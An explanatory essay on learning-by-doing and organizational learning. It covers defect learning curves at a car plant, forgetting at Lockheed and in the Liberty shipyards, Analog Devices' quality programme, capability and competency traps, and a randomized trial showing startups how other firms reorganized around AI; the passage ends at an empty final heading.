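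Economists call it learning by doing when an organization gets better at making something as it makes more of it. But experience does not always bring improvement. The Indian weaving mills, for example, were still making a lot of faulty cloth after years in business. Detailed records from an American car plant help explain what a factory needs besides experience to improve.

### Wright's aircraft and the power law

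In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the labour, materials and overhead needed to build each airframe fell as the total number built rose. Benkard (2000) explains in *Learning and Forgetting* that this work led engineers to accept a "20 percent learning curve", in which every doubling of the total cuts the inputs per plane by 20 percent. If the 100th plane takes 10,000 hours of labour, the 200th takes 8,000 and the 400th takes 6,400.

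A learning curve is the relation between cumulative output and cost or defects. The usual formula is a power law:

cost per unit = A × E^β

Here E is experience, usually the number of units made so far, A is the cost of the first unit, and β is a negative number. Doubling E always multiplies the cost by 2^β, so each doubling cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^β. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, 2^β is 0.8 and β is about −0.32. Most of the gains come early, because a firm that has built ten planes needs only ten more to double its total, while a firm that has built a thousand needs another thousand.

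Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright proposed three explanations for it. The formula only links cost to output. If a firm buys better machines as it grows, its costs will fall as output accumulates, even if nobody learns anything.

### From 70 defects a car to 10

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied an assembly plant of an unnamed major car maker, using records for nearly 200,000 cars, a full year's production. For each car, the plant's software logged several hundred operations, with the time of each and any problem. Some entries came directly from the tools, such as the torque a wrench applied to a bolt. A defect in these records is an operation that went wrong on the line, and workers sometimes corrected it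 before the car left.

The plant was close to starting over because the company had just given the car its first major redesign in six years, rearranged the line, bought new equipment and put workers into teams that shared tasks and rotated through them. The layout and tooling then stayed the same all year, so new machines cannot have caused the improvement that followed.

When regular production began in mid-August, the plant recorded about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later it recorded about 20, and by the following July about 10. A power law with β of about −0.3 fits these figures closely.

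| Rise in total cars made | Defects multiplied by | Fall in defects |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.81 | 19% |
| Tenfold | 0.50 | 50% |
| Hundredfold | 0.25 | 75% |

Total production rose a hundredfold in those eight weeks, so the formula predicts a fall from 70 defects to about 18, close to what happened. It also predicts slow progress afterwards. After 190,000 cars, the plant would have to reach a total of 1.9 million to halve its defects again. That would take about nine more years at the same pace, and the company had redesigned the previous version after six years.

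In the introduction to their working paper, Levitt and colleagues write that defects fell by more than 80 percent over the first eight weeks, a figure Chicago Booth repeats. In their results they report a fall of 70 percent, which matches the drop from 70 defects to 20 and is closer to the power law's prediction. The higher figure may cover a longer period, since defects on the first model were down 85 percent after 17 weeks.

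The plant's quality audits make it unlikely that workers simply stopped reporting problems as the year went on. Inspectors checked 15 to 20 finished cars a day and scored each fault, from 1 point for a slightly uneven gap beside the hood to 20 points for headlights that did not come on. Average scores also fell by about 70 percent in the first eight to ten weeks, and the most serious faults declined fastest.

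Defects were also associated with higher warranty costs. Among cars built in the same week, each extra defect went along with an additional 47.6 cents in warranty payments. Levitt and colleagues multiplied this by a fall of 60 defects per car and by 190,000 cars to estimate a saving of $5.4 million. The estimate applies the full reduction to every car, including those built in August, but leaves out claims made more than a year after production and any buyers the company would have lost if defects had not fallen.

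Some of the improvement only reversed the increase in defects caused by the redesign. At the end of the previous model year, after more than six years of building the old version, defects had been far lower than they were that August. They had hardly changed during that last year, so the plant had stopped improving with the old car and had to bring defects down again with the new one.

### Where the knowledge was

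Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first shift at their stations. They were probably less experienced, because most senior workers at the plant choose the first shift. Yet they did at least as well as the first shift from the beginning, and over the year they had 5 to 10 percent fewer defects. If the learning had consisted of the first shift's personal skill, the second shift should have started with far more defects.

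The second shift's early lead came partly from a setback on the first. For about three weeks, while the second shift was building up production, first-shift defects were about 15 percent higher than its learning curve predicted. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the plant had moved people from fixing first-shift problems to starting up the new shift. The newcomers may also have learned a lot from their week of watching the first shift, but it is hard to see how that could pass on nearly two months of learning, and it does not explain how they did better than the first shift.

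Absences also had surprisingly little effect on defects. A department with twice its usual number of absent workers had about 11 percent more defects. Over the year, the plant's average absence rate rose while defects fell, even with spikes in absences such as the one at the start of the deer-hunting season. But absences are a fairly weak test of whether workers held the knowledge. Team members rotated through each other's tasks, so when one stayed home, a colleague could take over. The result might have been different if half a team had left for good.

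A fifth of the stations on the line caused more than 80 percent of the defects. In a typical week, almost two thirds of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift were also in the worst fifth on the second. Each shift had its own workers, so this overlap suggests that unskilled workers were not the cause. The common cause could have been the equipment, the way managers ran the station or a bad batch of parts.

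Just over half of the stations that were in the worst fifth early on were still in it at the end of the year, although their defects had fallen by about the same percentage as elsewhere. Some assembly tasks are harder than others, and managers at the plant took up only the problems they could fix at a reasonable cost, so the remaining defects may not have been a missed opportunity. The records do not include what fixing them would have cost.

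One defect tended to lead to others, perhaps because a worker who stopped to fix a car had less time for the next. An extra defect on one car was associated with about a tenth of an extra defect on the next car and smaller increases on at least the next 14. By the end of the year, the plant had learned to prevent defects, but these knock-on effects were as large as at the beginning.

### New models on the same line

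The plant later added two more models on the same platform. All three had similar body frames, engines and transmissions, but each needed some parts and procedures of its own.

| Change | Defects on the new shift or model | Defects on existing production |
|---|---|---|
| Second shift, after 7 weeks | At or below the first shift's level at once | About 15% higher on the first shift for three weeks |
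| Model 2, after 17 weeks | High at first, level with Model 1 after four weeks | About 8% higher on Model 1 for five weeks |
| Model 3, after another 13 weeks | High at first, still about 16 per car over the last 12 weeks, compared with 8 on the others | Almost 30% higher on Model 1 for three weeks, no clear change on Model 2 |

New workers could take over an existing task without much loss, but experienced workers faced new problems when the car changed. Much of what the plant had learned, such as where to put a tool or how best to order a set of operations, was therefore specific to one model. Some of it carried over, since Model 2 started with fewer defects than Model 1 had.

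Model 3 was a specialized version of Model 1, which may explain why it disrupted Model 1 and not Model 2. The people best able to solve Model 3's problems were probably those who had been working on Model 1. A company that judged the launch only by Model 3's defects would miss the disruption to Model 1.

### Output as an opportunity to learn

In the published version of *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) concluded that workers were important in passing on the knowledge but did not retain most of it. Each team was responsible for five consecutive operations and had a whiteboard where workers wrote down problems. About every two weeks, managers and the team decided what to fix and how. They might move tools at a workstation or regroup the sequence of operations. The next worker at that station benefited from the change without needing to know about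 the original problem.

Levitt and colleagues therefore argue that making cars leads to improvement only indirectly, by revealing problems that managers can then solve. A plant whose managers ignored the whiteboards could make just as many cars and learn much less.

The learning curve could appear even if no one learned anything from building more cars. Managers might run the line slowly at first to leave time for fixing problems, then speed it up as the problems disappear. Defects would then fall as production rose. Levitt and colleagues found that defects followed cumulative output more closely than calendar time, but this does not rule out this explanation, because the time spent on fixes may well have grown along with output.

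The contrast with the Indian mills supports their interpretation, because most of the mills recorded defects before the consultants came but had no routine for acting on them. Still, the working paper does not link particular whiteboard notes to particular falls in defects, and Levitt and colleagues had no similar plant without whiteboards to compare. The evidence that the knowledge was stored outside individual workers is stronger than the evidence for how it came to be stored there.

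If this interpretation is right, the plant is a counterexample to the claim that organizations cannot improve without outsiders. It also supports the explanation that other firms miss gains because they fail to carry out improvements or keep them up. Unlike the mills, the car plant had made it someone's job to return every two weeks and deal with the faults.

### How much the car plant forgot

Organizational forgetting is the loss of accumulated experience over time unless new production or upkeep replaces it. It differs from the lapse of the consultants' practices in the Indian mills, and from the collapse of an improvement programme like the one at the chip maker Analog Devices, because a firm can forget in this sense while following all its usual routines. To measure it, Levitt and colleagues let experience shrink by a fixed share each week:

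experience this week = δ × (experience last week + cars made last week)

The retention rate, δ, was 0.965 a week in the weekly records and 0.985 a day in the daily records, or 0.927 over a five-day week. These rates imply that the plant lost between 3.5 and 7.3 percent of its experience every week. If it had made no cars for 45 weeks, it would have kept between 3 and 20 percent of that experience.

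A large loss of experience would have caused a much smaller proportional increase in defects. With 20 percent of its experience left, the plant would have had about 60 percent more defects, or 16 per car instead of 10. With 3 percent left, it would have had a little more than three times as many as before.

Even these losses are doubtful. The weekly estimate has a standard error of 0.023, so its plausible range includes a δ of 1, which means no forgetting. Allowing for forgetting also hardly improved the fit of the learning curve. Defects were highest on Mondays, as they would be if workers got slightly out of practice over the weekend, but Levitt and colleagues thought that other problems probably also contributed.

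A loss of 3.5 percent a week is about 14 percent a month, which seems much too fast if most of the knowledge was in tools and procedures. A likelier explanation is that the new models raised the average number of defects later in the year, when the learning curve predicted a steady fall. Levitt and colleagues estimated forgetting from the defects on all three models combined, so their formula could easily have counted problems with the new models as lost experience.

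### The airliner that became harder to build

Benkard studied forgetting at Lockheed, which built 250 of its L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. He obtained the labour hours for almost every plane. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours rose, reaching a second peak with the 181st plane in 1980. An ordinary learning curve cannot explain this rise, because it predicts that hours fall as the total number of planes built grows.

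Lockheed's output had meanwhile varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard therefore used a formula in which only recent production counts fully:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes made last month

He estimated δ at 0.96, which means 61 percent of the experience at the start of a year would remain at the end (0.96^12 ≈ 0.61). He estimated β at −0.63, so doubling the remaining experience would cut labour by about 35 percent. If Lockheed had built nothing for a year, its next plane would have taken about 36 percent more labour.

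With forgetting, a factory that produces at a steady rate eventually stops improving. Its experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, when each month's production only replaces the experience lost that month. A factory making 40 planes a year would level off at an experience of about 83 planes, and one making 20 a year at about 42. From then on, the slower factory would need about 55 percent more labour for each plane.

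Aircraft makers may be unusually prone to forgetting. Their work depends heavily on manual skill, and a crew may spend up to four weeks on one assembly before repeating it. Lockheed's union contract also let senior workers take better jobs when they opened and displace junior workers during layoffs. One opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard could not separate the effects of this turnover from the fading of individual skills. Brachet and David (2011) separated the two for ambulance companies in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* and attributed forgetting at least partly to a sizable decay in skills.

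### Was it forgetting?

In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, a shorter version of the L-1011. Benkard estimated that only 70 percent of the experience with one version carried over to the other. The first -500 therefore needed about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old type. Building both versions in equal numbers kept the labour per plane about 11 percent higher than if Lockheed had stuck to one.

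The new version, the -500, makes it harder to establish how much Lockheed forgot. An ordinary learning curve leaves about 45 percent of the variation in labour hours unexplained. Benkard's full model leaves only about 7 percent, but so does an ordinary curve that allows for production speed and a one-time jump in labour when the -500 arrived. Benkard still preferred forgetting as the explanation, because a one-time jump does not explain why labour hours had begun to rise before the -500 appeared or why the -500 itself became harder to build for about two years after its launch.

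Missing parts might explain both. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked as economists at Lockheed's rival McDonnell Douglas. They added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to a model of production costs. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may ask the maker to take replacement parts from unfinished planes. With these additions, the model closely followed the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, including a rise when the company was increasing output, and left little for forgetting to explain.

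When they applied the same model to the L-1011, they again found a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had. But they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so their L-1011 result is less certain than their MD-80 result.

They also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. They argue that supervisors and managers, who kept working on the line during strikes, preserved the organization's knowledge. But Benkard's estimates also predict only a small rise. A complete three-month stop, the length of Lockheed's 1977 strike, would leave 88 percent of the experience and raise labour by about 8 percent. The strikes were too short to distinguish well between the two accounts.

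### Liberty ships and their records

The dispute over Lockheed resembles an earlier one over Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards had forgotten very quickly. Peter Thompson later went back to the primary records in the National Archives. He found much slower forgetting and said the true rate might well be zero (*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, 2007).

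kingcnut, in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by César Hidalgo that puts the monthly loss at 15 to 25 percent in the 1990 study and 3 to 6 percent in Thompson's. The table converts these and the other estimates into what would remain after a year without production.

| Case | Estimated loss of experience | Left after a year without output |
|---|---|---|
| Car plant, weekly records | 3.5% a week | 16% |
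| Car plant, daily records | 7.3% a week | 2% |
| L-1011, Benkard | 4% a month | 61% |
| Liberty ships, Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15–25% a month | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson | 3–6% a month, possibly none | 48–69%, possibly all |

A yard that stopped for a year would have lost almost all of its experience at the 1990 rates, but kept about half or more at Thompson's. Both sides studied the same wartime programme, so their results differ because of the records and assumptions they used. Thompson's richer data let him account for changes in the mix of products, which matters because a yard that switches to a less familiar ship will need more labour even if it has forgotten nothing about the old one.

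Thompson's estimate deserves more weight for that reason, but it does not show that forgetting is negligible everywhere. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, an analysis of 2,732 quality initiatives at 295 suppliers of a carmaker, found that forgetting affected how much those initiatives improved quality.

### When investment looks like learning

An example with invented numbers shows how both kinds of error can arise. Suppose a shipyard's workers never learn or forget anything, but the shipyard keeps buying better equipment.

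| Ships built so far | Labour per ship (thousand hours) | What actually changed | What it looks like without records of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | | |
| 20 | 800 | New welding equipment | 20% learning from a doubling |
| 40 | 640 | New cranes | Another 20% from the next doubling |
| 41 | 800 | A more complicated ship, needing 25% more labour | Half of all experience lost |

A researcher who knew only the number of ships and the hours would find a perfect 20 percent learning curve. The jump back to 800,000 hours would look like sudden forgetting, because the curve predicts 800,000 hours for a yard that has built 20 ships. If the researcher also had records of the equipment and the ship types, they would find neither learning nor forgetting.

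This is a real concern for the Liberty ships, because wartime yards kept adding equipment after they had started building ships. Levitt and colleagues cite Thompson's earlier study of the yards as a warning that unrecorded inputs can create false learning curves. The car plant they studied largely avoids the problem because its tooling was fixed for the year. Lockheed also made few significant changes to its process once production began.

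### Why a firm might leave a working process alone

Aircraft executives told Benkard that changing a production line can reduce productivity, even when the change is meant to improve efficiency, because it disrupts workers' routines. Companies therefore keep their current process for as long as they can. This hidden loss of productivity could make a seemingly neglected improvement less attractive.

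Suppose a new way of fitting cabins would cut labour by 5 percent once workers were used to it, but would make 10 percent of Lockheed's experience useless. These figures are invented, but we can use Benkard's estimates to calculate the effects. Losing that experience would raise labour by 6.9 percent, so at first each plane would take about 1.5 percent more labour than before (0.95 × 1.069 ≈ 1.015). At a steady production rate, Lockheed would need about six months to get back to the old level and a little over a year to make up for the early losses.

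After that, the change would bring gains for as long as production lasted. A manager who judged it by the first few planes would probably cancel it and lose those gains. But if the line had only a year left to run, keeping the old process would be the right decision.

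## Analog Devices and a quality programme that succeeded and then faded

Aircraft makers avoided changing their production lines partly because a change would lower productivity at first. The American chip maker Analog Devices had the opposite problem in the late 1980s. Its quality programme made the factories far more productive within about three years, but profit fell, the company laid off nearly 12 percent of its employees, and the programme then stalled. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1994) reconstructs the story from interviews, company records and a computer simulation.

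Analog's chips convert between analog and digital signals in products such as disk drives and medical instruments. Its sales grew by an average of 27 percent a year until the early 1980s, when it badly missed its five-year goals. Ray Stata, the founder and chief executive, blamed the company's management rather than the economy. He created the post of vice president for quality and gave it to a consultant, Art Schneiderman. From 1987 the company trained its staff in total quality management. In this method, the people who do a job form a team, find the main cause of defects, test a remedy, check the result and move on to the next cause.

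### How fast defects can fall

Schneiderman set the teams' targets with a rule he had drawn from other companies, that a team using these methods well halves its defects in equal periods of time:

defects after t months = minimum + (starting defects − minimum) × 2^(−t/h)

The minimum is the lowest level the process could reach, and h is the half-life, the number of months it takes for avoidable defects to fall by half. The half-life depends on how much a team fixes in each round of testing and how long each round takes. A team that removes 10 percent of the avoidable defects per round has a half-life of about seven months if each round takes one month, and about 20 months if each takes three. This rule differs from the learning curve at the car plant, where each halving of defects took far more cars than the one before.

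*The Half-life/Complexity Matrix*, by Schneiderman, puts the average half-life, the time taken to halve avoidable defects, at one month for the simplest processes and 22 months for the most complex. Involving more departments slowed improvement two to three times as much as difficult technology did. In a passage Schneiderman quotes in *The First Balanced Scorecard*, Stata wrote that Analog used half-lives to set its five-year goals, and he mentioned half-lives of nine to twelve months. Over five years, a twelve-month half-life reduces avoidable defects to 1/32 of their starting level, and a nine-month half-life reduces them to about 1/100.

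The rule is better for setting ambitious targets than for predicting what a typical company will achieve. Schneiderman writes in his strategy+business article *Are There Limits to Total Quality Management?* that he based it on nearly 100 examples of exemplary use. He also admits that his complexity ratings were somewhat subjective.

### The factories improved and the laboratories did not

| Measure | At the start | July 1990 | July 1992 |
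|---|---|---|---|
| Defects per million in products shipped | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Deliveries on time | 70% | 96% | 89% |
| Average yield (share of chips that work) | 26% | 51% | 49% |
| Manufacturing time | 15 weeks | 8 weeks | not given |

A tenfold fall in defects over three to three and a half years implies a half-life of 11 to 13 months, close to the one Stata had in mind. But product development time had hardly changed by 1990.

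Complexity only partly explains this. Sterman and colleagues assumed that development time could fall with a half-life of 24 months, which would have removed about 70 percent of the avoidable delay in three and a half years. But Schneiderman had a small staff and needed early successes to convince sceptics, so he spent much of his time on projects likely to succeed quickly. Requests for help also came mainly from the factories. Engineers considered the quality effort "crap," according to Stata, and many thought its methods interfered with their autonomy.

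### More chips than customers

When yield doubles, a factory gets twice as many working chips from the same silicon. Higher yield and faster production roughly doubled Analog's capacity, which Schneiderman said spared the company from building a new plant that would have cost about $100 million. But to use the new capacity, Analog had to sell far more chips.

Analog Devices' sales records for 1970 to 1991 show why rapid growth was difficult. Sales of a typical new product roughly doubled each year for the first several years, but levelled off after six to eight years. Rapid growth therefore required a steady supply of new products, but product development, unlike the rest of the company, had not sped up. Better quality might have won customers from rivals, but the rivals were adopting the same methods.

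Analog's pricing made the problem worse. The company set prices by multiplying production cost by its customary ratio of just over two, which left enough to pay for research, sales and management. Between 1985 and 1989, production cost per unit fell by 16 percent and prices by just over 17 percent, but the other costs fell by only 9 percent. The dollar figures below are illustrative, chosen to fit those percentages.

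| | 1985 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a chip | $100 | $83 |
| Production cost | $48 | $40 |
| Research, sales and management | $39 | $36 |
| Operating profit | $13 | $7 |

Operating profit for the whole company fell from $46.6 million in 1985 to $6.2 million in 1990, and the share price fell from $24 in July 1987 to about $6 in November 1990. A recession in the chip industry contributed, and an $18 million restructuring charge may account for part of the fall in profit. Sterman and colleagues argue that the recession was only part of the cause, since Analog did worse than the rest of the industry.

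They don't conclude that Analog should have gone without the programme. When they ran their simulation without it, the company lost most of its customers to better rivals and began major layoffs in 1989, a year earlier than with the programme. How fast it declined depended on how quickly they assumed rivals would improve.

### The first layoffs

The low share price made Analog cheap to take over. Under pressure to cut costs, it merged operations, moved about 150 manufacturing jobs to the Philippines and Taiwan, and made the first layoffs in its history. The manager of one division's quality effort said that employees at one plant had worked very hard on the programme and that the company had then moved their operation abroad.

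Until then the number of improvement teams had grown steadily. Schneiderman said that afterwards "people didn't want to improve so much that their job would be eliminated." The steel workers who kept quiet about labour-saving ideas had the same worry. Late deliveries rose from 4 percent in 1990 to 11 percent in 1992. Hewlett-Packard had ranked Analog first among its suppliers in 1989, but Schneiderman recalled that it later put Analog second on its list of the ten worst.

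In strategy+business, Schneiderman gives another reason for the stall. When progress levelled off after nearly four years, the 21 senior executives blamed their own failure to show commitment. He suggested that each use the methods on the most important problem he faced. Almost all refused, and one said he had no time to waste on something that would not work. Schneiderman came to suspect that they were partly right, because the methods suited factory problems with separate causes better than strategic problems whose causes interact. Progress levelled off at about the same time as the layoffs, so it is unclear from the timing whether the layoffs or the limits of the methods mattered more.

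By 1993 morale had largely recovered, and a second round of quality work focused on product development and other areas that the first had missed. Lower costs, an economic recovery and the purchase of a competitor had helped bring the share price back to about $20. In the mid-1990s, according to Ray Stata's website, the company shifted its leadership training from total quality management to the quality of leadership. In 2001 it was still developing the programme's scorecards, which track quality measures alongside financial ones, according to Tuck School of Business' *Analog Devices, Inc. (B)*.

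### The capability trap

Analog's improvement work stalled after it had succeeded, but in many other companies such work never gets started because everyone is too busy. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain this with a model built around capability, or how much a process produces per hour of work. Capability is a stock, a quantity that builds up and drains away like water in a tub. Time spent on improvement adds to it, while worn machines and outdated procedures reduce it.

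A simple version needs two equations:

output = capability × production hours

monthly change in capability = a × improvement hours − d × capability

In this invented example, a team has 100 hours a week and spends 80 on production and 20 on improvement. Its capability is 10 units per hour of production, so it makes 800 units a week. Capability decays by 5 percent a month (d = 0.05), and each weekly hour of improvement adds 0.025 units an hour to it each month (a = 0.025). The gain and the loss are both 0.5 units an hour each month, so output is steady. The table shows what happens if the team permanently moves ten hours a week from production to improvement, or the reverse.

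| Time since the change | Weekly output with 10 hours of improvement | Weekly output with 30 hours of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 900 | 700 |
| 3 months | 836 | 750 |
| 6 months | 781 | 793 |
| 12 months | 693 | 861 |
| 24 months | 581 | 948 |
| Eventually | 450 | 1,050 |

Cutting improvement work raises output for about five months. By the end of a year, later losses have cancelled out the extra units, so the year's total looks normal even though weekly output is down by 13 percent. The equations overstate the long-run gap because they leave out how improvement gets harder once a team has fixed the easy problems.

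The cut becomes a trap when managers hold the team to a fixed target. If the target rises to 850 units, the team can meet it for a little over two months by moving ten hours from improvement to production. Moving five more hours extends this by about six weeks, and moving the last five extends it by a month. Less than five months after the first cut, the team has no improvement time left, its capability is 15 percent lower, and output is about to fall below the target again.

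Escaping the trap means accepting lower output at first. In the example, a team that adds ten hours of improvement work needs about 15 months to make up the lost units. If the plant will close within a year, its manager is right not to try, as some steel managers may have been. Otherwise, the trap keeps the plant from carrying out an improvement that everyone wants.

At BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, a team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the plant burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. People on the team had known about the waste and how to stop it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman report that these people had believed there was no time or money for improvement and that such problems were outside their control.

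### Why managers blame the workers

Managers may not notice that they are in the trap. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager wants six more hours of productive work per person each week and pressures staff to deliver it. They find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that each person had been slacking for six hours a week, when the real figure was two. When capability falls months later, the obvious explanation to the manager is that staff are slacking again.

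In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) looked for this pattern in the electronic parts division of an American car maker. Repenning interviewed 56 people about two projects led by the same executive, one to speed up manufacturing and the other product development.

The development project required engineers to learn new design software, document their work for reuse and pass regular reviews while still meeting their usual deadlines. On a pilot project, their computers were at first too weak to run the software. Engineers told Repenning that they liked the new process but had no time to follow it. Managers said that the engineers lacked discipline, and one attributed this to Western culture. Engineers also hid delays from their bosses and called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club". When managers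 discovered such shortcuts, these seemed to prove that the engineers needed closer supervision.

Before the factory project, supervisors there had also been under pressure to meet daily targets, and some kept secret stocks of parts to make their machines always look busy. The executive found that one product spent 18 days in the plant, but workers or machines did something useful to it for only about two hours, or 0.5 percent of that time. Between 1988 and 1995, the division cut its average manufacturing time from about 15 days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the division could cancel two of five planned plants.

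Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to delay. Factory changes showed results within months, while a development project took more than three years, during which staff, technology and competitors changed. One supervisor also credited the factory's success to a decision to fix problems instead of looking for someone to punish. But the projects differed in many other ways, including the tools they needed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of delay.

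### When practice makes a better method look worse

In the capability trap, a process gets worse because nobody has time to maintain it. An organization can also get stuck because it has become very good at an inferior method. Barbara Levitt and James March (1988) call this a competency trap in *Organizational Learning*. (Barbara Levitt is a sociologist, not the economist who studied the car plant.) Good results with the old method lead people to use it more and get better at it, so they never get enough practice with the superior method to make it worth using.

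Suppose an engineering team's first design with its old method took 100 hours, and each doubling of experience cut the time by 20 percent. Its 64th design takes about 26 hours. A new method would take 40 percent less time at any level of experience, but the team has no experience with it, so the first design takes 60 hours and the fourth takes 38. The team would need about 13 designs with the new method to get down to 26 hours. A manager who tried it on four designs would have accurate figures showing that it was slower, and would reject the better method.

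According to Levitt and March, the trap is most likely when the new method is only slightly better. It is also more likely when an organization chooses quickly between methods, and less likely when it learns a new one quickly. A manager who understands this can let the team practise before comparing results, but cannot know in advance whether the new method will ever catch up, because most of the organization's evidence is about the method it already uses.

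### Cases, simulations and statistics

The evidence for these explanations comes mostly from case studies and simulations. The Analog simulation closely reproduced most of the 12 series of company data that Sterman and colleagues checked, such as sales, yield and share price. But they had no data on employees' commitment, which drives the collapse in the model, and they already knew what had happened at the company. More impressively, the model produced the second round of quality work before they had evidence of it. Repenning (1994) tried to generalize the explanation with a simpler model in *Modeling the Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality and Productivity Improvement Programs*, but this was another simulation and added no data from other firms.

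The chemical company Du Pont is a better comparison. In 1991 it spent 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did, yet its plants ran less of the time. It then held workshops in which employees played a game based on a model of the trap and formed teams to prevent breakdowns.

| | Plants that used the programme | 23 comparable plants that did not |
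|---|---|---|
| Rise in running time between pump failures, per doubling of experience | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | −20% | +7% |

Du Pont did not choose the plants at random, so those that took part may have had more motivated managers. The results also cannot separate the effect of understanding the trap from the effect of the extra maintenance. Company-wide job cuts later limited the programme's expansion.

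Statistical studies of total quality management have produced mixed results. The US General Accounting Office studied 20 finalists for a national quality award and found that their quality had improved substantially but their returns on assets and sales had barely improved, a pattern similar to Analog's. Ernst & Young found in 1991 that firms using the methods grew no faster and were no more profitable than similar firms. Later work by George Easton and Sherry Jarrell, and by Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal, found that firms with serious programmes outperformed their competitors. These firms had stayed with the methods or won awards for quality, so they may have been better run in the first place.

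None of these four studies tests the capability trap directly. Repenning and Sterman predict that it will be most common where improvements take longest to produce results and where people and machines have the least spare time. Researchers could test this by setting aside a few hours a week for improvement work in randomly chosen plants. The closest evidence from a randomized trial supports the theory only partly. In the treated Indian mills, directors' lack of time explained far fewer of the dropped practices than the arrival of a new plant manager did.

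## Startups shown how other firms had reorganized around AI

Many old factories fall into the capability trap because they have to keep meeting their targets while they change how they work. A four-person startup has few routines to undo, and its founders can change almost anything without asking permission, but it can still miss many ways of using free AI tools. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, gave 515 startups the same tools and technical training, and showed a randomly chosen half how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The startups shown these examples went on to earn 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group.

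### The same tools, a different workshop

The trial took place in the AI Founder Sprint, an online programme for young companies that the business school INSEAD began in September 2025. Buteau's commentary *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports that about half of the firms had launched a product and 55 percent had customers, but only about a third had revenue.

Every firm got about $25,000 in credits and software from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, plus three hours of technical training a week. Founders in both groups also competed for $100,000 in funding. The groups had different weekly one-hour workshops and some different optional talks. In their workshop, the 260 control firms learned standard startup methods, such as how to describe an ideal customer and test an idea. The 255 treated firms studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI.

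Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes four of these companies. FazeShift, which collects payments on invoices, started from an eight-step process in which clerks copied data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. It had AI carry out the whole sequence and left people only the unusual cases. The founder of Ryz Labs gave the same product description to several AI coding tools at once and tested the results with users, instead of spending months on one version. Gamma used AI to create and test product changes, so one manager could do what had taken a team. Ranger first sold software testing as a manual service, learned which steps were routine and automated those. It also put off raising money from investors.

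### The mapping problem

Kim and colleagues wanted to test whether firms miss out on gains from AI because of what they call the mapping problem. A firm may have good AI tools but not know which parts of its work they could improve, or how. A founder who asks only how AI could help with today's work will probably use it to draft emails or fix code. These uses save some time, but the firm may not produce much more.

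Nielsen gives the example of a job with ten steps that take equally long. If AI doubles the speed of one step, the whole job still takes 95 percent as long. If a different person does each step, output may not rise at all, because work piles up at the next slow step. To double output, the firm has to speed up or remove most of the steps, as FazeShift did. These changes are complementary, like teams and job security in the steel mills.

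Both groups had the same tools and training, so neither access to AI nor technical skill can explain the difference between them. The effect also did not vary with founders' technical backgrounds, according to *The Mapping Problem*, a detailed blog post about the paper that thinkingaides wrote with AI assistance.

The trial's design does not separate the effect of learning how other firms used AI from the effect of being encouraged to use it. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) wrote in the trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, that the workshops would explicitly encourage founders to apply AI across their firms. Some founders may have already known of a use and acted on it only because someone raised the subject every week. A third group, urged to use AI everywhere but given no examples, would have shown how much the examples contributed.

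### More uses, more tasks and more revenue

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Launched a product | 4.7 percentage points more likely |
| Gained paying customers | 11 percentage points (18%) more likely |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | No change |

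The additional uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The additional tasks were also internal, such as building a product or a financial model. The number of sales calls and investor meetings stayed the same.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes an estimate from the paper that each additional use of AI led to 0.85 more completed tasks and about 26 percent more revenue. This is the overall result expressed per use, since 2.7 extra uses at 26 percent each multiply revenue by about 1.9 (1.26^2.7). The estimate is correct only if the workshops raised revenue entirely by adding uses of AI. If they also led founders to pick a better product or price, each use raised revenue by less than 26 percent.

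Treated firms wanted about $220,000 less capital than control firms, which implies averages of about $337,000 and $557,000. These figures are what founders expected to raise, and the workshops could have changed those expectations directly. Founders learned from Ranger's story that they could raise money later, so some may have lowered their targets without becoming more efficient. The labour result also comes from founders' hiring plans, though *AI-Native Firms* finds that startups built around AI are 25 percent smaller than comparable ones.

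### How far to trust the revenue figure

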